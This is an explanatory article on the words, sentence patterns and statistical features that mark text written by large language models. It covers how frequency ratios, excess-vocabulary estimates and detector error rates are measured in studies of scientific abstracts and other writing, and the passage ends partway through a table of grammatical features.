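# Characteristic Words and Structures of Text Written by Language Models

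## What counts as a tell and how one is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on a very large collection of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models an everyday writing tool, and readers soon noticed that certain words (most famously "delve"), sentence patterns and layouts appeared too often in the output. A tell is a word, pattern or statistical property that is markedly more frequent in LLM text than in comparable human text. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which human text is comparable.

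### How a model writes

A model works with tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model then repeats the calculation for the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems draw at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, and raising it gives the unlikely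 ones a better chance.

A model has a habit when, at many points in many texts, it is more likely than a human writer to use a favourite word. Nothing in this loop forces the word to appear, so it may be absent from any particular text.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009, like scraps from several web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone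 through the second stage, answered the same words in two sentences, with the dates of Bush's time in office.

That second stage, post-training, turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes its usual parts. The model first learns to reproduce example answers to requests. In preference training, which follows, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. (Developers now often add rewards for answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.) Example answers teach the model one token at a time, whereas preference training rates a whole response, and Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Post-training is therefore an obvious possible cause when a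 phrase is common in an assistant's prose and rare everywhere else.

### Rates and ratios

Since a habit is a matter of probability, measuring one takes two bodies of text and a count in each. Suppose a word occurs in 2 of 10,000 human texts and in 40 of 10,000 LLM texts. The frequency ratio is the LLM rate divided by the human rate:

(40 / 10,000) ÷ (2 / 10,000) = 20

*Antislop* (2025) applies this formula to single words and to sequences of two or three words. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Google's model gemma-3-12b, the highest ratios reached 85,000. A ratio can get this high when human writers almost never use a phrase, because the calculation then divides by nearly zero. A handful of extra human examples would lower it sharply. Even in the example above, two more human texts with the word would halve the ratio to 10. If a phrase never appears in the human text, the ratio is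 undefined. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in English text from a range of models and not once in the matching human corpus. The shorter "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the model text and 7 times per million in the human text, a ratio of about 32.

The ratio also understates the rise of common words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports the frequency gap, which is one rate minus the other. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found the word "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, where the earlier trend predicted 33%. That is a ratio of only 1.5, but a gap of 17 percentage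 points. The imaginary word with a ratio of 20 has a gap of 0.38 points. The rise of "these" therefore involves far more abstracts, though nobody would call it a typical LLM word on reading it.

The result also depends on whether one counts occurrences or texts. Milička and colleagues found that the seventh most frequent four-word sequence in the Czech half of their corpus was the word for "against" repeated four times, because one model had got stuck in a loop while writing a single text. Counting the share of texts that contain a sequence, as Holzwarth and colleagues do for words, keeps one repetitive text from distorting the ranking.

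### One word in one text

Even a ratio of 20 is limited evidence about a single text. In the example, 9,960 of the 10,000 LLM texts lack the word, so a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence. Its presence is stronger evidence, but two human writers also used it, and how much suspicion it justifies depends on how common LLM text is in the collection being checked. Writers also have favourite words. A writer who likes this one will use it in everything they write, and averages over 10,000 texts don't reveal such individual habits.

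Common words have the opposite problem, because they also appear in many papers written without LLMs. For a comparison between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words associated with LLMs. In 2022, 83% of the biomedical papers in their collection contained at least one of these words, as did 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries. Treating any such word as proof of LLM use would have flagged most of that year's papers, even though ChatGPT did not exist for most of the year. By 2025 the overall share had risen to 95%. A rise of that size is meaningful across more than a million papers, but it doesn't show whether any particular paper was written with an LLM.

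### Three ways to compare

Researchers get the two bodies of text in three main ways, and each confounds the effect of LLMs with something else.

The simplest is to compare writing from before and after ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues took 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, fitted a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022, and extended the line to see what human writers would have done without LLMs. The excess over the line also puts a floor under the share of papers with LLM help. Call that share s, the observed rate of a word q, its expected human rate h and its rate in LLM-assisted papers m. Then:

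q = (1 − s)h + sm, and so s = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody knows which published papers had LLM help, so m cannot be measured from them. But m cannot exceed 1, so s must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h). The ordinary word "these" alone gives a lower bound of 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25% of abstracts.

This design has the advantage of using real writing by real authors, but language also changes for reasons other than LLMs. Kobak and colleagues also saw a burst of new vocabulary during the Covid pandemic, although it consisted almost entirely of subject words such as "respiratory", while the excess words of 2024 were almost all style words. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, tracked "red", "blue" and "yellow" as a control group, assuming that LLMs neither favour nor avoid colour words. This control helps detect changes in the database, but it would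 miss a new fashion in academic prose. People may also pick up LLM vocabulary from reading it, or drop a word because it has become embarrassing. Holzwarth and colleagues discuss both effects and cannot say which is stronger. Either way, a line fitted to 2018–2022 becomes less reliable each year.

A matched corpus lets a researcher compare human and model writing without relying on changes in published writing over time. The researcher collects human texts, has models write on the same topics or from the same openings, and compares the results. Milička and colleagues began with 500 British English texts in many genres, old enough to be almost certainly human. They gave the first 500 words of each to a range of models and kept the remaining 1,500 or so for comparison. Base models received only the passage, while post-trained models also needed an instruction to continue "in the same manner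 and style", since without one they tended to analyse or summarise it. The phrase "a testament to the" was rare or absent in the output of base models and frequent in that of post-trained models from several companies, a difference that comparing published writing over time could not have shown.

A matched corpus, though, measures a particular model under a particular prompt. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before a conversation), the model refused 7% of the English passages. With the plain instruction at the same temperature, it refused none. They also removed openers such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation" from the clean version of the corpus, which makes that version suitable for studying vocabulary but unsuitable for studying openers.

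The prompt can have a large effect. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators wrote new prompts aimed at the differences they had noticed between human and LLM text. With the same models, readers' accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Estimates of how much LLM text is in circulation also depend on the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that tried to estimate the missing m by prompting models. For computer-science abstracts from early 2024, one study estimated 35% LLM use and the other 18%.

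Giving a model the same topic as a human writer does not give it the same knowledge. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, illustrates topic matching with a paper on citizens' complaints about pollution in China. The model receives the title, the section and the first 60 words, and must write about 550 more. Readers see two continuations and have to guess which is the model's. One explains what share of firms went into the treatment groups in which cities, and the other speculates about incentives for officials and polluters. A model cannot know how the experiment worked from a title and 60 words, so if its prose is vaguer than the economists', the vagueness is only partly a matter of style and partly due to missing information.

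The third design keeps the content and changes the wording. Researchers give an LLM a finished human text and ask for a better version. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) did this in *Beyond Via* with 2,000 abstracts from January to October 2022. They used a short prompt that began "Revise the following sentences" and a longer one that cast the model as a professional editor. The preferred words still varied with both the model and the prompt, but rewriting does keep the subject the same. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared originals with their rewrites and found that the meaning stayed close across all the models and prompts tested.

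A model that rewrites an abstract keeps the author's argument and order of points, so the result will hardly show how the model structures a text it writes from scratch. The strength of a tell also depends on how heavily the model edits. Geng and colleagues found that newer models' rewrites share more wording with the originals, but they warn that this may only mean the models changed less. At least for scientific papers, editing may be a more realistic test than writing from scratch. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, argue that researchers mostly use LLMs to improve text they have already written.

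Miletić and Falk also show how using two designs together can help separate changes in style from changes in topic. They compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 passages from 2022 with prompts like those colleagues and students said they used. In the real papers, "prompt" became more common and "embedding" less common because the field had moved on to new methods. "Utilize" also became more common relative to "use". The words that shifted in both comparisons were nearly all general vocabulary, which is good evidence that LLMs caused the change in style and had little to do with the change in topics.

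The two comparisons disagreed on one feature, stopwords (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). The later papers contained more of them, while the LLM rewrites contained fewer. Stopwords were the most important feature separating the two periods in the real papers, so someone who studied only those papers might well have concluded that they were a tell. Agreement between designs seems to be better evidence for a tell than a large ratio in any one of them.

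### Error rates and AUROC

Goldsmith-Pinkham describes deciding whether a text came from an LLM as a classification problem, in which each text has a true label that someone tries to predict. Software that predicts the label is called a detector. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it classifies as LLM text, and its false negative rate is the share of LLM texts that it classifies as human.

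Most detectors produce a score and then apply a cut-off. Suppose one gives these scores to ten texts, with higher meaning more like an LLM:

| True source | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| LLM | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

A detector's false positive and false negative rates need to be read together, because changing the cut-off can lower one while raising the other. With a cut-off of 0.50, the detector wrongly flags one human text in five and misses one LLM text in five, so both rates are 20%. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 clears every human text, but the detector then misses two LLM texts in five, so the false positive rate falls to 0% and the false negative rate rises to 40%.

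AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen LLM text scores above a randomly chosen human one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The table gives 25 pairs of one LLM text and one human text. The LLM text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with a respectable AUROC, the false positive rate can be unacceptable at the cut-off people use.

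Miletić and Falk used 24 linguistic features to separate paragraphs written before ChatGPT from those written after it, and reached an AUROC of 0.65. Many of the later paragraphs were presumably written without any help from an LLM, so even a perfect detector of LLM text would have scored well below 1 on that task. The imaginary word from earlier is a much worse detector. Flagging every text that contains it gives a false positive rate of only 0.02%, but a false negative rate of 99.6% and an AUROC of 0.502, counting ties as half.

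## Overused words

Much of the evidence on overused words comes from biomedical abstracts, because databases hold millions of dated ones. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, published in final form in *Science Advances* in July 2025, borrows its method from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic. Those studies compared the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years, and Kobak and colleagues made the same comparison for the frequencies of words.

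### Finding the excess words

They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and recorded which words appeared in each abstract, ignoring repeats. They also removed text such as copyright lines from 286,744 abstracts, because when a journal starts printing such a line in its abstracts, the words in it seem to become more common.

For each word they then calculated an expected frequency for 2024, meaning the share of abstracts that would have contained it if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had simply continued:

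expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

A word that appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022 has an expected frequency of 1.6% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, the study kept its expected frequency at the 2022 level, which makes any excess smaller. The study left out 2023 because LLMs might already have affected that year's abstracts. Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, and the same group's later study, by Holzwarth and colleagues, used five.

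The excess gap and excess ratio are the frequency gap and ratio from before, with this expected frequency as the human rate. "Delves" had a ratio of 28.0 in 2024, so 27 of every 28 abstracts with the word were in excess of the trend. Its gap was still tiny. By the count in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* (2024), all forms of "delve" together appeared in only 0.59% of PubMed entries from the first part of 2024, so "delves" alone can hardly have had a gap of more than about half a percentage point. "Potential" is the opposite case. Its gap was 5.2 percentage points, but roughly a quarter of PubMed entries already contained the word in 2022, which puts its ratio at only about 1.2. (The preprint from the middle of 2024 has lower figures for both words, a ratio of 25 and a gap of 4.1 points.)

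Kobak and colleagues counted a word as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio was above a cut-off that depended on how common the word was. They found 190 excess words in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. High ratios had occurred before, such as 40.4 for "zika" in 2017, but no word had a gap above one percentage point between 2013 and 2019.

The team labelled all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 as content words or style words, working in alphabetical order with the years hidden. Content words were mostly nouns. Nouns dominated the excess words of the pandemic years because a new disease brings names for viruses, drugs and public measures. Of the 379 excess style words in 2024, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives. This is probably because an author who asks an LLM to polish an abstract has already fixed its subject. The model has to keep the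 name of the protein, but it can change the verb that connects a result to a conclusion, or the adjective that describes the result's importance. In a 2023 abstract that calls for "a comprehensive grasp of the intricate interplay" between two things, only the names of those two things are specific to the research.

### A lower bound from many words

On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman objected to the preprint's estimate that at least 10% of the year's abstracts involved LLM use. Even if ChatGPT had written every abstract containing a form of "delve", that would account for only 0.59% of the year's abstracts. However, the estimate hardly depends on "delve". Some LLM-edited abstracts contain "crucial" and others contain "insights", and counting abstracts that contain any of a group of words can catch both.

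Kobak and colleagues measured the share of 2024 abstracts that contained at least one word from a group, and subtracted the share expected from earlier years. Adding up the gaps for single words would have counted some abstracts twice. They used two groups with no words in common. The first contained every excess style word below a certain frequency. They chose the limit that gave the largest gap, 13.6 percentage points, which left 291 fairly rare words. The second contained ten common words picked by hand, and had a gap of 13.4 points: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for the share of 2024 abstracts that went through an LLM. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this means at least 200,000 papers.

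The true share of LLM-assisted abstracts, s, is probably much higher than the gap. The gap equals s(m − h), which matches s only if every LLM-assisted abstract contains a word from the group and no human abstract would. Suppose that 60% of LLM-assisted abstracts contain one, against 30% of human ones. A gap of 13.5 points would then mean that LLMs had a hand in 45% of abstracts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives a real example of this limit. A GPT model used its most common marker, the Korean for "in particular", in 47% of the abstracts it wrote. Counting that word alone could never give a bound above 47%, even for a journal written entirely by the model.

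The bound varied widely within PubMed. It was about 20% in computational fields and for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, but about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, and 41% for computational papers from China. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to ask for help, but native speakers may also be quicker to notice an odd word and delete it, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kobak and colleagues suspect that actual use everywhere is closest to the highest bounds, because those come from places where authors do the least to hide LLM use. That seems too strong, since some of the variation could easily reflect real differences in use. In 2025 the gap between countries was still wide. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use at 85% of papers from South Korea and 28%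 from the United Kingdom, but they also counted words, so their estimates don't settle how much of the gap is real.

### Estimating the share directly

A mixture estimate tries to go beyond the lower bound by also measuring how LLMs write. Weixin Liang and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2024. They measured word frequencies in human-written papers and in text they generated with an LLM, then looked for the mix of the two that best matched the published papers. This method estimates the share of LLM text in the whole collection but does not classify individual papers.

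If a single word appears in 10% of human abstracts, 40% of LLM abstracts and 16% of published abstracts, the estimated share of LLM text among the published abstracts is (16 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 20%. The gap between the published and human rates alone would only show that the share is at least 6%. The estimate depends on the 40% figure, however. If the LLMs that authors actually use put the word in 25% of abstracts, the same published rate means that the share is 40%.

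Kobak and colleagues report that Liang's group estimated LLM use in early 2024 at 7% for Nature Portfolio journals and 17% for computer-science preprints. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's later work covered more than a million papers and found signs of LLM modification in up to 22% of computer-science papers by late 2024.

Word frequencies from Miletić and Falk's comparison of language-technology papers allow a rough estimate of the share of LLM text. "Enhance" occurred 127 times per million words in papers from 2020 to 2022, 403 times in papers from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, and 1,306 times in passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had improved. The estimated share is therefore (403 − 127) / (1,306 − 127), or 23%. The same calculation gives 14% for "utilize" and 38% for "comprehensive". None of these is a serious estimate, because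 the improved passages came mostly from introductions and many authors will have used other models or prompts. A proper mixture estimate combines many words to even out the differences between them.

### What the favoured words replace

Miletić and Falk also looked at words that became less common. About 13% of the shared vocabulary changed significantly in frequency between their two periods, and nearly as many words fell as rose. Formal words tended to replace plain ones with much the same meaning. "Utilize" doubled in frequency while "use" fell by about a tenth, although "use" was still ten times as common. "Good" and "very" also declined. Among longer phrases, "provide valuable insight into the" went from almost unused to regularly used, and "we can see that the" fell by a third.

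Authors also began to use some words differently. "Utilize" once tended to mean using something to its full potential, but in the later papers it more often means "use". "Ensure" narrowed towards guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a set of annotations.

Miletić and Falk showed 20 researchers in the field pairs of passages, each a human original and its GPT-3.5 version, and asked which was clearer, more exciting, more authentic and more trustworthy. On a scale from −2 to 2, the GPT versions led by 0.44 on clarity and 0.25 on excitement, with a very small lead on authenticity and no reliable lead on trustworthiness. Five of the researchers gave interviews afterwards, and their comments on LLM writing were mostly negative. The study is a small pilot, but it suggests that one reason authors accept these words is that each seems to improve its sentence, while the repetition is only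 noticeable across many papers.

### "Delve" after it became famous

"Delve" had been gaining on "explore" in PubMed since 2009, years before ChatGPT, as Language Log points out. But between 2022 and the first part of 2024, forms of "delve" rose from 35 to 591 per 100,000 entries, a far larger increase than any before.

In March and April 2024, several papers identified words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common almost immediately after the earlier papers appeared. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but is unlikely to arouse suspicion, continued to become more common, while "is" and "are" continued to become less common.

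*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) has yearly figures for abstracts from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. They show the share of abstracts that contain each word:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
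| thus | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Geng and Trotta believe the use of "delve" fell because authors learned which words looked bad and removed them, either by editing or by telling the model to avoid them. When they told GPT-4o mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", those words became rarer in its revisions but did not disappear. Another group of researchers attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The timing fits Geng and Trotta's explanation better, because the fall began in April, and a new model would take time to affect finished abstracts.

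By July 2024, press coverage was listing "underscores" alongside "delves", yet "underscore" became more common in MDPI abstracts in 2025. Notoriety probably started the decline of "delve", but it cannot be the only factor that determines which words keep becoming more common. Changes in the models may well be another.

Whatever the cause, the decline makes a fixed word list less useful every year. In the invented example above, a word appears in 40% of LLM-written abstracts. If authors or newer models cut that to 20%, a gap of 6 points means 60% LLM text instead of 20%, and anyone still calculating with the old figure will miss two thirds of it. Kosch and colleagues found that well-known marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Someone who counted only those words could mistake the drop for researchers in that field giving up on LLMs.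 The absence of "delve" from a single text is now even weaker evidence that a person wrote it than it was in 2023.

### LLM words in human speech

People may also pick up these words and use them without a model's help. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looks for this in speech, because a writer can paste in a word that never becomes part of their own vocabulary. The study had ChatGPT edit human abstracts and compared the words before and after to find which ones it prefers. It then searched for those words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found the same pattern. It next examined 1,407,131 podcast episodes, which cover subjects as far from academic work as sports. The podcasts are better evidence, because a talk may follow a script that ChatGPT helped to write.

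The words also rose in podcasts, and Kosch and colleagues note that the study used a synthetic control to link the rise to the release of ChatGPT. A synthetic control is a weighted blend of other trends, chosen to match the trend being studied before the event, and it estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT. This is a better comparison than a straight line, but it still assumes that nothing else pushed the same words up at the same time.

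The evidence is much weaker for writing, because any recent text may have passed through an LLM and researchers have no obvious way to collect a large sample of new human prose. Kobak and colleagues expect the effect on human vocabulary to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing, which is plausible but a guess. Human prose was also changing on its own. For example, words in CHI papers were getting longer before ChatGPT was released.

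When people start using LLM words themselves, the estimated share of LLM text becomes too high, whereas the decline of "delve" makes it too low. Suppose the invented word now appears in 13% of human abstracts, while the line from earlier years still predicts 10%. The true share of LLM text is then (16 − 13) / (40 − 13), or about 11%, but the calculation still gives 20%. With enough uptake, even the "lower bound" could exceed the true share. It also becomes less fair to suspect someone of using an LLM because of a particular word, since they may have learned it from a podcast.

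### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The overall trend is still steeply upward. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) repeats the method of Kobak and colleagues for one branch of engineering, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* adapts it to Korean. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) gives a new mixture estimate for astronomy. The table lists these results alongside the biomedical figures of Holzwarth and colleagues. Figures within a row can be compared, but estimates cannot be compared with lower bounds.

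| Texts | Kind of figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | Estimate | 31% | 53% | – |
| Astronomy papers | Estimate | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half) |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | Lower bound | 15.3% | 26.9% | – |
| Korean journal abstracts | Lower bound | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% |

"Delve" accounts for almost none of the increase in marker words. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, it rose from 0.7 to 8.1 uses per million words of abstract, or about one use in every 120,000 words. Meanwhile, the share of abstracts with no marker words fell from 67.0% to 45.6%. The increase was similar in the body of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 words that had surged in preprints, and between 2015 and 2025 their rate grew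 by 128% in abstracts and 131% in the body. Biomedical papers that use "underscore" also repeat it more, with the average number of uses rising from 1.22 in 2022 to 1.76 in 2025, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025).

The astronomy study is the most careful attempt so far to account for fading words. If marker words are 50% more common than they would be without LLMs, perhaps a fifth of papers use them at 3.5 times the human rate, or perhaps every paper uses them at 1.5 times that rate. Word counts alone can't distinguish the two cases. Saad and Ting therefore use 392 papers whose authors disclosed using an LLM, almost always to improve grammar or clarity, to measure how often LLM-assisted papers use the words in each period. The rate fell from 3.5 times the human rate in early 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026, so a growing number of papers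 each overused the words less.

This method works only if authors who disclose using an LLM write like those who use one without disclosing it, and only 0.81% of papers in 2025 disclosed LLM use. The 2025 estimate would rise by 22 percentage points if disclosing authors used marker words twice as heavily as the others, and fall by 4 if they used them half as heavily. The estimate is just as sensitive to the assumed trend in human writing. The 54% figure assumes that human use of these words kept rising as it did before 2020. If human use had stopped changing in 2020, the figure would be about 80%.

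Saad and Ting also found that longer papers can inflate estimates of LLM use. This may affect the most striking biomedical figure, the estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89% of full papers from December 2025 show signs of LLM help. Saad and Ting applied the same method to full astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025, but they got 51% when they ran it on words like "galaxy" and "observed", which LLM use should not make more common. Astronomy papers had grown from about 4,500 to 6,400 words in ten years, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on 255-word extracts, where length cannot have this effect. Their results for December 2025, which are safer to rely on than the 89%, were 67% for abstracts, 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

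## Recurring sentence patterns, punctuation and lists

Sentence patterns are harder to remove than single words. An author who hears that "delve" looks suspicious can just delete it, but removing a pattern usually means rewriting the sentence. Patterns are also harder to count. Software can find every "delve" in a million abstracts, but a search for "not" followed by "but" also returns sentences that don't use the "not X but Y" pattern, such as "The shop had not opened, but we waited".

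### Wikipedia's list of signs

The best-known catalogue of these patterns is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors who look for undisclosed LLM text in the encyclopedia. Its examples come from real articles and drafts. According to Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*, one part of the guide covers language and tone, and another covers style, including lists, emojis and em dashes. The guide also covers chatbot remarks that careless editors have pasted into articles along with the text.

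The page is not official Wikipedia policy. It warns that people also write this way, since LLMs learned from human writing, and that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. Summaries of the page can be less careful. For example, Beutler Ink's *How to Spot AI Writing, According to Wikipedia* selects seven patterns for business readers and calls them "pretty much dead giveaways".

The editors have seen thousands of LLM texts, so their guide is a good place to look for possible tells. But they did not count how often the same patterns occur in human articles, so the guide can't show how much more common they are in LLM text. Researchers have since counted three of the main patterns: denial followed by correction, groups of three, and em dashes. The entries on emojis and on undue emphasis on symbolism still seem to rest mostly on the editors' experience, but they can still be useful. *LLM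 writing is shallow and superficial* (Hicks, 2025) reposts the guide's section on language as a checklist for undergraduates who want to make their essays less superficial.

### Denial followed by correction

In one pattern, the writer rejects one idea and replaces it with another. An invented example is "This is not a garden. It is a conversation with nature." Academic prose has a less emphatic version, such as "We treat fatigue as a signal rather than a nuisance."

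Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, compared 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from January to September 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words. The pattern "X, not Y" rose even faster, about tenfold after correcting for false matches. Its uncorrected rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20, but when the team checked samples of the matches, 38% of those from 2019 were genuine, against 94% of those from 2026. "Instead of" became less common over the same period, so authors aren't simply drawing more contrasts of every kind.

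The team also gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked them to write a full paper for each. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, 18 times the rate of 0.11 in the human originals. The older GPT-4o used it 0.08 times per 1,000 words. Revision by human authors doesn't seem to remove the pattern. Among 793 papers from 2026 with more than one version online, the latest version had slightly more uses than the first.

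Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, though each would find at least one in about half of the 2026 papers. The annoying uses more often dismissed the rejected idea, as in the invented sentence "We rely on evidence rather than guesswork", where no competent person would defend guesswork.

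Whether models overuse the pattern also depends on the kind of text. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude write short texts in several genres, and counted "not X, but Y" and close variants per 10,000 words. In speeches, the models used these forms 33.5 times and human speakers 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2, and in journalism and encyclopedia articles the rates were about equal.

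These results are only suggestive. Boggia made seven comparisons, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The human speakers also included Lincoln and Jefferson, whose style differs from that of modern speeches. The counts may also be inaccurate. When Boggia checked a detector for the Italian version of the pattern, 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% of its matches in human text were. If the English detector has the same fault, the human rates are too high, and models use the pattern in speeches more than humans do by a larger margin than the counts show.

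The habit also appears in Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports that models use the equivalent construction more frequently than people do, and that more of their uses deny something the context gave readers no reason to consider.

Some evidence suggests a rise on the web too. In Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, which covers 490,000 English web pages, denials followed by corrections rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026. But two thirds of that rise had happened by the middle of 2023, which seems very fast when LLM text was still new. A change in the mix of pages could explain part of it. Counts with no human baseline are even harder to interpret. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, reports that Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents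 from 2025, but executives often used this sort of phrase before they had chatbots.

### Groups of three and hedges

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative essays from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 150 human essays from before ChatGPT, half of them by experts. Groups of three, such as "bold, timely and humane" (an invented example), were nearly twice as common in the LLM essays as in the expert ones. The human essays contained more than twice as many rhetorical questions as the LLM essays. Because groups of three were only about twice as common in the LLM essays, finding one is weak evidence that a language model wrote a particular text.

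The evidence on hedging is contradictory. A stacked hedge puts several qualifications on one claim, as in "This may potentially suggest that, in some cases, the policy could help." Bakhshi separated markers of real uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to limited evidence, from performed hesitancy, such as calling a question complex without saying what is uncertain. Performed hesitancy appeared at twice the rate in the LLM essays as in the human ones. However, the prompt may have caused some of the difference, because it told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty" and the human essayists had no such instruction.

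*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found the opposite when people and LLMs tried to influence quiz-takers' answers. The people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Both results can be right, because a persuader has good reason to sound certain. Together they make it hard to defend the common complaint that LLMs hedge everything. Neither result directly measures stacked hedges. Bakhshi's method only records whether a sentence contains each kind of marker, so repeating the same kind makes no difference.

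### Grammatical habits

The fullest comparison of grammar is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), which appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which covered academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and post-trained versions of two sizes of Llama 3. After the team removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had output from all six models.

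Software then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how English varies between situations. These are some of GPT-4o's frequency ratios, with invented examples:

| Feature | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She closed the shop, leaving the lights on." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied surprised nobody." | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the expansion of the port" | 2.1 |
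| Phrasal coordination | "a quick and cheap repair" | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken." | about 0.5 |

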